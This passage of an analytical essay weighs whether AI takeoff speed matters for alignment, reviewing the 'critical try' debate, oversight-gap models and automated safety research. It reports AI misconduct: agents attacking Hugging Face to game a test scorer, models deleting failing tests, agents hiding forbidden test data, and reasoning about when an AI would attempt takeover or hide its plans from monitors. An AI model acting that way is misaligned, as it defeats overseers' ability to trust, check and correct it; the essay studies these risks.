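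These results are based on ratings that models gave, which may not reflect how the models work internally. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, which is well behind the current ones. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which human-like answers came from internal representations organised differently from people's. In the review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the linguist Shalom Lappin similarly concludes that models are often impressively fluent but tend to process language differently from people. The actress analogy would lead us to expect this, at least for concepts.

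### Reasoning: readable, but not always used

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a chance to notice strange thinking. This works only if people can follow the text (legibility) and the model uses the steps it writes down (faithfulness).

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested the faithfulness of 16 models' written reasoning by measuring how often a step was necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. The paper calls such reasoning decorative. o4-mini and R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did depend on their steps. The main tasks were classifying texts as positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems, which a strong model may be able to do without working anything out. One model that needed few of its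 steps on those tasks needed 48% of them on medical questions, so the low figures may partly reflect easy questions. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever further training they receive, which is encouraging.

Legibility is a separate problem that depends on what developers reward. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training a model only to get correct answers lowered its legibility score by 2.1 points, while training it only to be faithful raised the score by 1.5. Both changes are small, and the scores came from an AI judge, which may find a text clear when a human reader can't follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that each step can make sense on its own while the text skips reasoning that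 only a strong model can fill in. A capable model could therefore rely on every step it writes and still leave its overseers unable to check the argument.

### Errors: familiar kinds in unfamiliar places

People and models often make the same kinds of mistake. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared over 1,700 people with two reasoning models on puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. To reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer, an AI searched for small changes to the correct rule that would produce that answer. It found such changes for about half of the human errors and a slightly larger share of the models' errors. Both people and models tended to oversimplify, to settle for rules that fitted only some of the examples, and to rely on the wrong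 feature of the grid.

LeGris and colleagues then trained programs to tell human errors from machine ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the programs scored 0.68–0.77 when the model that made the errors was less accurate than people, but only 0.57–0.63 when it was more accurate. The more accurate models' mistakes were harder to distinguish from human mistakes. But the comparison covers only errors that a small change to the rule could explain, and the strangest errors may be among those left out.

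Two other studies found human-like mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models and found that stronger models made a larger share of their logical mistakes in the way a psychological theory predicts for people, with a moderate correlation of 0.36. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, found that in 15 of 22 conditions, one small model's answers matched individual people's as closely as those people matched themselves.

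People and models often struggle with different tasks. In the grid puzzles, success rates across tasks correlated at only 0.30–0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49–0.82 between one model setting and another. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 current models on questions that most people find easy. Across 19 types of question, the types that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a correlation of –0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

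That reversal probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and they scored people on a larger set than the models. But the models were also inconsistent in a way that would surprise an overseer. When one of the better models made mistakes on a group of four near-identical questions, they were usually all on the same question. Someone who can count the mugs in one photograph can generally count them in a similar one, but overseers can't assume that of a model.

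Unfamiliar errors make a model harder to trust, but they may also be easier to catch, since a person will often see at once that a model has miscounted the objects in a picture. An AI overseer may be less useful here, because it will tend to miss the same things as the model if they share blind spots. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they rarely failed the other three. Shared blind spots are a good reason to keep some people involved even when AI reviewers are more accurate on average.

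### Aims: the Hugging Face agents

The best recent evidence about AI systems' aims comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from the evaluation group METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning and report that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped to trick the automatic scorer into giving them a pass.

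Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions. The agents usually knew the attack was out of bounds, but ethical doubts seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

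Collier could fairly call these motives familiar. Students cheat on exams, and people go along with a group when they know better. Even the loyalty to other agents may have an ordinary explanation, since one OpenAI researcher said that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. But how far the agents went looks alien. Hundreds of them attacked an outside company over a test score, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for agents they had only just encountered. The attack was also harmful despite its familiar aims, so overseers can't take much comfort from understanding a motive afterwards.

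The numbers are rough. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the motives and had no time to check the labels carefully. The model that did the labelling, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The labels also rely on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of their motives. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. An agent that wants to complete its task and one that wants a high score from whatever is grading it would both have studied the scorer, but they might act very differently on ungraded work.

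## The argument that speed does not decide the outcome

Investigators could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face because the attack ended and people were still in charge of the agents. Engineers in most fields learn this way, by finding out why something failed and building the next version differently. The gap thesis is about a failure that would leave nobody able to build the next version.

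Yudkowsky and Soares make the case in prose, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will keep improving until it outdoes humanity at predicting and steering the world.
2. Beyond some level of capability, people can't undo a failure of alignment or learn from it.
3. Methods that people have tested only below that level must therefore work above it the first time. This is the *critical try*.
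4. A continuous path from below that level to above it doesn't remove the need.

Conclusion: fast or slow arrival leads to the same result.

None of the premises includes a date or a rate. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states in a heading that takeoff speed "doesn't affect the outcome", and that a possible fast takeoff is a reason to act soon. Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting for clear signs of danger to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. Hominids took millions of years to get halfway and two days to travel the rest. This is advice about when to act, and someone who rejected the gap thesis could also accept it.

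The premises imply that a fast takeoff and a slow one end in the same test, which people must pass without first practicing under real conditions. The conclusion that speed does not decide the outcome also requires that people fail the test in both cases, and that needs a separate argument.

### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to the first point at which AIs have a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do, and no longer on their being unable to take over. People may not recognise this point when it comes, and getting through it once doesn't end the risk, since somebody may later build an even more powerful AI.

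A critical try isn't necessarily risky. Carlsmith points out that someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets only one try at finding out whether it contains a deadly poison, and this is no reason not to drink. Having a single critical try is worrying only if there is some further reason to think that failure is likely.

Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of the advantage.

| Form | What it would take for AIs to win | Can people prevent it? |
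|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because keeping the AIs from communicating isn't enough |
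| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a long period, without any agreement | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to correct each case |

Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another AI later does the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. If they are a few days apart, people may lose control of both. The example shows that a point of no return can depend on how quickly people respond as well as on how capable the AIs are, although the time between incidents is not the same as takeoff speed.

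### Premise 1: AI will outdo humanity

Few critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in this debate dispute that AI could surpass people. MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues that there is no ceiling at human level, and defenders of the book point out that chess and Go programs went straight past the best human players. Boaz Barak (2025), who works on alignment, agrees in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that AI will eventually far exceed what people could do in 2025 in fields such as hacking. But he objects to the idea that AI will pass human level all at once. He argues that AI's strengths and weaknesses don't line up with ours, so different skills will pass human level at different times.

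That seems right, and the uneven scores in the section on the capability gap support it. But the premise requires only that AI eventually gets ahead, in whatever order. It is also a forecast of what will happen if development continues, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent that outcome by stopping development.

### Premise 2: there is a point of no return

Clara Collier, replying to Max Harms's defence of the book, argued that no particular IQ makes an AI able to take over the world, because that also depends on the world it faces. The book's scenario relies heavily on biological engineering, and the biologists Collier consulted doubted that an AI could manage it without many rounds of slow experiments in real laboratories. Collier expects a wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but can't overthrow humanity alone. What happens in that range would depend heavily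 on how people respond, perhaps with AI help.

Harms argued in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence that can take over the world, so if people build one by mistake, it takes over. Collier replied that this is true by definition, and that it doesn't follow that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. She is right about the logic, because defining "It" this way doesn't establish how much ability a takeover requires.

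In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) lists ways to raise the requirement. AI companies could make it harder for a model to steal a copy of itself, and biology laboratories could tighten security. Cheap, fast language models could read everything a more capable AI writes and look for signs of malice. Billions of other capable AI agents may also exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and some might resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side.

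The critics leave much of premise 2 intact. Barak grants that if AI models were deeply embedded in our infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could cause any amount of damage, quite possibly including human extinction. In Carlsmith's terms, this is the coordination or the short-term correlation form, and it doesn't require any single AI to be a match for humanity. The critics have shown that the point of no return depends on everybody else's defences as well as on the AI's intelligence, and people can improve those defences if they have time.

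### Premise 3: the methods must work the first time

In her review, Collier argued that the book's "one shot" claim assumes, without saying so, that today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. Harms replied that this confuses useless preparation with insufficient preparation. If astronomers spotted an asteroid heading for Earth very late, there might be time for only one attempt to deflect it. Our existing spacecraft and knowledge would help, but we would still get only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone.

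The asteroid illustrates Harms's point that people can have relevant experience and still have only one try, but it is a poor illustration of the claim that speed doesn't matter. A participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a 2026 essay by Yudkowsky, observed that an asteroid is better understood as a time limit. With an early warning, people could launch a mission, see how it went, and launch another, while with a late one they might not have time for any. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because however early people built it, they would have to wait for the asteroid to arrive to find out whether it worked. The gap thesis holds only if superintelligence is like the shield, so that more time would not give people another try.

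In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which NASA launched in 1975. After six years on Mars, its battery was wearing out. No technician could reach it, but the engineers had made sure that they could change its software from Earth, so they sent an update. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to aim its antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers had years of experience with the lander, but one mistake still cut off their only way to repair it.

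Critics have long suspected Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Paul Christiano accused him of sliding between "alignment must work on the first critical try" and "nobody can learn anything about alignment before then". Yudkowsky's earlier list of dangers, *AGI Ruin* (2022), does say that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. A defender in the 2026 discussion compared the dispute to a painter who already knows that selling paintings brings in money, asks whether this month's sales will bring in enough to cover the rent, and is told only that selling paintings brings in money.

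This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't settle how many useful rehearsals would come before a lethal problem. There could be many or none. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Another participant in the 2026 discussion proposed that a try counts as more of a "first" the less it resembles all the earlier tries put together, which makes the premise a matter of degree.

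Having only one try also does not mean that failure is likely. Each side in a war may get only one chance at a decisive campaign, and one of them usually wins. In 1940, France and Germany each had one chance, and Germany succeeded in getting past the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications.

### Premise 4: a smooth path doesn't help

Barak makes the strongest case for gradualism in this debate. He argues that if AI improves continuously, "we have more than one chance to get it right", because AI won't go from assistant to destroyer overnight. He expects increasingly large accidents well before one that could kill everyone. He also expects noticeable intervals between AI matching a top human hacker, a top hacking team, and a leading state. In the meantime, people would be using better AI for defence.

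According to *Continuity Assumptions*, the intervals should help because a continuous path passes through intermediate systems. These include AIs that are slightly superhuman in one field but bad at planning a takeover, and AIs that try to deceive people but aren't good at it. Researchers could study deception in those systems while it was still easy to catch.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on Barak's post that people can observe failures and learn from them in one regime, while in the other "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition is smooth, methods developed in the first regime must still work in the second. The book's supplement compares this to testing a colleague, Bob, as the pretend dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still beat him up.

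Barak replied that in reality there would be many Bobs. The early ones would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and others might run a town and then a province. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. Each generation of AI poses a slightly harder problem than the last, so researchers only have to extend their methods one step at a time.

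This exchange also clears up a dispute about whether the book's argument needs a sudden jump in ability, as Collier thinks it does. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night, realises that it can get around its restraints, and has a plan to take over the world. A defender of the book replied that Sable has the same general abilities as before, only stronger, and that the book mentions models from 2024 that had already thought about avoiding retraining. Collier then asked why the lessons from those models wouldn't carry over to Sable.

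Her question seems to imply that either Sable is much like earlier AIs, and people can learn from them, or it isn't, and the story depends on a jump in capability. Some people with views close to Yudkowsky's do rely on a jump. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* explains "we only have one shot" by predicting a sharp discontinuity in capability. Kraus also suspects that the book assumes one, since he can't see why else there would be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs too strong to stop. But Yudkowsky's answer to Barak doesn't need a jump, because the AI may hardly change from one month to the next and still face a new choice once takeover becomes possible.

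A smooth rise in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI has aims its overseers wouldn't accept, and it values continued good behaviour at 1, a successful takeover at W, and a failed takeover at 0. If it maximises expected value, it will attempt a takeover once its chance of success exceeds 1/W. If W is 10, it acts when its chance passes 10%, and roughly nine in ten such attempts fail, so people would probably get a warning. If W is 1.25, it waits until its chance passes 80%, so its first attempt would probably succeed.

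So continuous progress guarantees neither a warning nor a surprise. Much depends on what the AI expects to lose by waiting. It might gamble early if it expects developers to replace it with a model that has different aims, as one of Barak's commenters suggested, but it could wait if it regards later models as allies. Barak doubts that an AI would both care only about takeover and identify with its successors enough to wait for them.

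Another commenter put the difficulty more precisely. Suppose that AIs above capability level X can reliably hide their plans, and that AIs can take over once they reach a much higher level Y. People can then catch and study plotters only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The plotters they catch may also be a misleading sample, because AIs that are easy to catch probably differ in other ways too. If AI took ten years instead of ten weeks to rise from X to Y, people would have more time for other research, but they still couldn't learn from plotters' mistakes, because they wouldn't see any.

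This is the strongest argument for the gap thesis, and it depends on X being well below Y, so that AIs become good at hiding bad behavior well before they become dangerous. If they become dangerous first, we will see the growing accidents Barak describes. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for him so far, because the agents wrote down reasoning that investigators could read afterwards, which puts them below X. This doesn't show whether any AI is already above X, because nobody would have caught such an AI.

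Warnings are useful only if people act on them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even what people call slow progress is fast enough to leave only one real shot, after plenty of clear warnings that people ignore. Barak accepts that people might explain the failures away, but he would say they had many shots and missed them all, rather than just one.

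### Could fail or will fail

MacAskill also criticised the book for relying on a discontinuity in capability. Mowshowitz replied that it explicitly doesn't, and that the mild jump in its story isn't part of its argument. Mowshowitz is right that the four premises don't rely on one. MacAskill made a better objection in his answer to Rob Bensinger, who had told him, as Harms told Collier, that present work on alignment is insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, since future work may include help from AIs near human level, and people may have gained extra time by keeping those AIs under control or making deals with them.

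The premises imply that alignment has to work in conditions where nobody has tested it, so it *could* fail. To conclude that it *will* fail, Yudkowsky and Soares add a judgment about how hard the problem is. They support this judgment by comparing alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small mistakes can be disastrous. Harms's essay quotes Peter Wildeford's summary of the book, which compares the task to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on the first attempt.

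These comparisons are reasons to expect trouble, but we can't use them to estimate how much. Nuclear reactors mostly work, as Barak points out, and most spaceships have come back safely. Kraus adds that AI differs from all of these technologies, so analogies alone can't show that failure is nearly certain.

A large enough chance of killing everyone is a reason not to build something, even if that chance is not close to 100%. Collier would accept a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, but she objects that the actual title needs a much stronger argument. MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 10% and still thinks the risk is enormously important. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried than MacAskill, also considers Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, but he thinks their argument against building superintelligence holds even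 for someone with considerably more doubt than they have.

The premises support well the claim that a slow takeoff could also end in disaster, and none of the critics has refuted it. But it does not follow that the chance of disaster is the same at either speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff had a 95% chance of killing everyone and a slow one had a 70% chance. Both would be extremely dangerous, but slowing down would still cut the risk by 25 percentage points.

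The supplement's heading says that speed doesn't affect the outcome, while the text below it says only that it doesn't matter *much* whether AI surpasses us quickly or slowly. Harms, who works at MIRI, supports rules that would slow AI down. He imagines Yudkowsky replying that a smooth decade of progress would still end in death, because our civilisation couldn't get through the whole list of problems in time. Someone could accept every numbered premise and still disagree with that claim about how much a decade would help.

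The book's conclusion, stated in full, also depends on the superintelligence being built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares often drop this condition, and said he was fairly sympathetic to the version that keeps it. Techniques and understanding change, so a slower approach to superintelligence makes the condition less likely to hold when somebody builds one.

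More time might not be enough. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one participant doubted that a three-year window with near-human AIs would change the practical conclusion, since the work done in it might be too rushed and sloppy to save anyone. Three years is a short time to solve a hard research problem, though, and in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky wrote that he did not consider any of the difficulties impossible if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. The retries may matter more than the hundred years, because with them there would be no critical try. But a participant in the 2026 discussion said Yudkowsky thinks good theory would help a lot on the critical try even without retries, and researchers need time to develop good theory.

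## How speed can change the size of the gap

An AI's overseers can improve too. If they improve with time, slower AI progress lets them improve more before the AI becomes dangerous. They would still face a critical try, but with better methods and a smaller gap. This is the main argument that speed matters, and it depends on what makes oversight improve.

### A model of gap and speed

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI and its overseers both start at 1000 points on a single scale, and that the AI becomes dangerous at 1800. The AI gets there in 40 months if it gains 20 points a month, and in 10 months if it gains 80. The table shows the gap when the AI reaches 1800, under four assumptions about oversight.

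| How oversight improves | Gap if the AI gains 20 a month | Gap if the AI gains 80 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 800 | 800 |
| 10 points a month | 400 | 700 |
| Half a point for every point the AI gains | 400 | 400 |
| 10 points a month, plus a quarter of a point for every point the AI gains | 200 | 500 |

Speed changes the size of the gap only to the extent that oversight improves with time, rather than only with AI. In the second row, the overseers reach 1400 in the slow case and 1100 in the fast one, so the slow case ends with a gap 300 points smaller. Speed makes no difference in the first row, where the overseers never improve, or in the third, where they improve only as the AI does. In the last row, they improve in both ways. Help from AI narrows each gap by 200 points, but the gap is still 300 points smaller in the slow case.

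The same model as a formula is

gap = 800 × (1 – h – m/a)

where *a* is the AI's monthly gain, *m* is what oversight gains each month, and *h* is what oversight gains for each point the AI gains. Slowing the AI helps more when it is already fairly slow. With the second row's numbers, cutting its pace from 80 to 40 points a month narrows the gap by 100 points, and cutting it from 40 to 20 narrows it by another 200.

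Gradualists think *m* is large. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that it is close to zero, because lessons from weak systems won't hold for strong ones. Or they could grant that it is large and say that the overseers would lose anyway. If these points were Elo ratings for the oversight contest, slower progress that narrowed the gap from 700 to 400 would raise the overseers' expected score from just under 2% to 9%, and they would still probably lose. People who expect AI to do nearly all the safety work may also think speed matters little, but because they think *h* is high.

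The model treats the danger point as fixed. Better defences would raise it, which gives time a second way to help.

### Why oversight needs calendar time

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, says in the 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that "safety progress takes time." Carlsmith thinks this holds even if AIs do most or all of the alignment research, because it still matters how long they have to do it. In the model, help from AIs raises *m*, the monthly rate. But AI can speed up AI development too. If it doubles both rates, so that oversight gains 20 points a month and the AI gains 40, the gap at the danger point is still 400, and the AI gets there in half the time. AI help narrows the gap only if it speeds up oversight by a larger factor than it speeds up AI.

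Adding researchers can't fully replace time either, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others and people need time to be persuaded. Mathematicians often accept a correct proof within months, but geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics. Everyone with enough computing power to build a dangerous AI would have to understand and use the safety methods, much as engineers everywhere follow the rules for building bridges. Concern about bias in machine learning became close to a consensus in about five years, but didn't produce practices that everyone follows. Even a ten-year takeoff may not save anyone if the necessary research takes eleven years.

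Governments also take time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It illustrates this with the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

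If everything sped up equally, history would just play out faster. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people don't think or learn ten times faster when technology advances ten times faster, so the effect is like keeping technology at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even with a superintelligence's advice, treaties can take years to negotiate, and terms of office last years. The paper acknowledges that AI advisers might help a lot, and it doesn't claim that fast progress would be worse overall. It also covers risks well beyond AI takeover, including new weapons and people using AI to seize power.

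The thought experiment probably makes institutions look more rigid than they are. Carlsmith notes that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War, and governments might move quickly again if they recognised an emergency. So for some decisions, the slowest step may be agreeing that there is an emergency.

### What a few extra years would change

The most detailed argument about speed took place in the discussion under MIRI's essay *The Problem*. Critics disputed the essay's claim that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips people almost immediately. They said this was false of chess, Go and programming. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human play to far beyond it, and Go programs took about eight years to go from playing passably to beating everyone. A defender of the essay conceded that the claim was hyperbole but maintained that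 the essay's main point, that there is a lot of room above human ability, was still right.

The critics cared about the wording because it left out the years that they thought might decide the outcome. Buck Shlegeris argued that if AIs with roughly human-level broad skills existed for several years before far more capable ones, everyone would see that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could study when such AIs misbehave and use them for safety work. Developers could also use them, under close control, for jobs that they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. One critic guessed that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

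Yudkowsky replied with the critical-try argument, retold as a story about a city that raises a dragon, which is just as deadly if it takes a decade to grow instead of a day. Shlegeris agreed that some risk would remain but said the story doesn't show that the methods would *probably* fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. Shlegeris also distinguished between when AIs start plotting and when they could win. If plotting starts much earlier, people can experiment with ways to prevent it. If it starts much later, they will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help. Gradual progress makes a gap of months or years between the two points more likely.

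Yudkowsky then illustrated the danger with rough numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between the systems people can safely study and the ones that could kill them. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and correctly imagine another six, which leaves six that nobody foresaw. Two-thirds of the safety methods still work after those six changes, but one-third fail and everybody dies.

One participant pointed out that this ending assumes people need every method to work. If three methods each have a two-thirds chance of working, the chance that all three work is 30%, but the chance that at least one works is 96%. Monitors can be redundant in this way if any one of them can raise the alarm. The 96% figure assumes independent failures, which seems optimistic because AI models share blind spots.

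Another participant doubted that so many things would change at once if progress were gradual. In the model above, if something important changes every 100 points, an AI gaining 80 points a month poses a new problem about every five weeks, while one gaining 20 a month poses one every five months. The slower pace may give researchers time to fix one problem before the next arrives, which is a practical reason to prefer it. The same participant accepted that some changes could still come together, for instance if many AIs decided at once that joining a revolt had become worthwhile.

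Yudkowsky thought this overestimated society. He wrote that safety methods were already failing, since Anthropic's model Sonnet was deleting tests that its code didn't pass, and that nobody had halted development to fix the problem. He doubted that two more years would be enough for Anthropic. But he granted that if a couple of years would produce a solution, people might get those years by less drastic means than shutting down superintelligence research worldwide. Both sides therefore agree that the value of extra time matters for policy, but they disagree about how much people would achieve with it.

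### Do safety methods carry over?

Overseers keep what they gain each month only if their methods still work on the next generation of AI, which is sometimes a different kind of system altogether. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who recalled that advanced AI had once seemed likely to come from agents that learned from scratch by playing games and would have little knowledge of human values. Language models instead arrived with a great deal of knowledge about what people want, which Leike thought made alignment a lot easier. This shift also suggests that safety research can lose some of its value if it starts before anyone knows what kind of AI it is for.

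Reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored, is a more encouraging example. A participant in the MIRI discussion cited a graph in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and said that reward hacking had become less common even as models grew more capable. But developers had kept improving their methods, so the decline shows that they could keep up with one well-known problem, not that an old fix had kept working.

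Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether fixes carry over to larger models. They gave teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure at a time, such as deception, flattery or leaking private information. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a way to train a small model out of the failure, tried it for about half an hour and received a score. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. The leading methods improved the models for all ten failures on tests the agents had never seen. They also helped when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

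After six hours of trial and error, the agents also beat the best human ideas on average. The comparison was uneven, because the 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher.

An earlier Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, shows how a method that works in one setting can fail in another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one without holding it back. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of tuning older methods, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days.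 The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they implemented it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of particular models and data.

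Both experiments show that AI can speed up safety research when there is a reliable score to improve. Even then the agents need watching, since Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents that hid their use of forbidden test data. Nobody has a comparable score for how an AI will behave once it could take over the world. The step to a larger model was also small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, though this measures computing power and better algorithms rather than model size. Neither experiment compared the boost to safety research with the boost that similar agents give to AI development, and that comparison determines whether the gap narrows.

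One participant in the MIRI discussion gave a hopeful estimate of how much alignment research AIs could do in two months. Suppose a company has aligned AIs that match the best human experts, run at about 50 times human speed, and can together do three million years' worth of work in a year. If the company spends a fifth of that work on alignment, two months would be worth about eight years of research by 10,000 people. A MIRI contributor objected that this assumes the AIs are already aligned. The first participant answered that the problem would then mostly be aligning AIs of roughly human ability, which lack a superintelligence's most frightening properties. If that is right, slowing progress is most worthwhile when AIs are near human level.

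### Hurrying now to go slowly later

Some people conclude from this that AI developers should move faster today. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 post by two writers outside OpenAI, reconstructs the case from OpenAI's statements without fully endorsing it. They argue that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and lawmakers can respond to dangers they have seen. They also argue that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon, while the leading companies are few and might still agree to slow down together.

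In the model, a shorter route could be safer. Suppose oversight gains 10 points a month until the AI reaches 1600, and 30 a month after that, because researchers then have a powerful system to study. An AI that gains a steady 40 points a month becomes dangerous after 20 months, when the gap is 500. One that gains 80 a month up to 1600 and then 20 a month becomes dangerous after 17.5 months, when the gap is 425.

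The post also discusses the risk of *compute overhang*, meaning computing power that people have stockpiled but not yet used to train AI. A pause on large training runs could create an overhang, and AI might leap ahead when the pause ended. In the earlier example, oversight gains 10 points a month and the AI gains 20. If developers pause for a year when the AI reaches 1400, and stockpiled chips then let it gain 80 a month, the gap at the danger point is 430 instead of 400. A pause of more than 15 months would still narrow the gap.

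Better algorithms could also accumulate during a pause. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could do eight times as much after a two-year pause. But he expects ideas to come more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power to test them. A pause that also covered chip production would leave a smaller stockpile of chips. A commenter on the 2023 post thought chip factories might be easier to coordinate than software, because they depend on a fragile international supply chain.

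Other commenters pointed out that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because a company that hurries now may not be able to slow down later. Two of them weighed the value of a pause using figures that were not based on measurements. One estimated that a pause gains six months now and loses three months later, so it is worthwhile unless a later month is more than twice as valuable. The other guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the pause a bad trade.

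*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of how long to wait. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the real system exists, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. For many settings of the model, it is best to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it fully. The best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and mostly pointless if it hardly improves.

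The windfall is an assumption, however, and Yudkowsky would dispute it, since an advanced AI might behave well only while people are studying it. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day, which makes delay look more harmful. Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission, and estimates that a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. By that standard, even fairly slow safety research could justify waiting a few years.

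### Complacency

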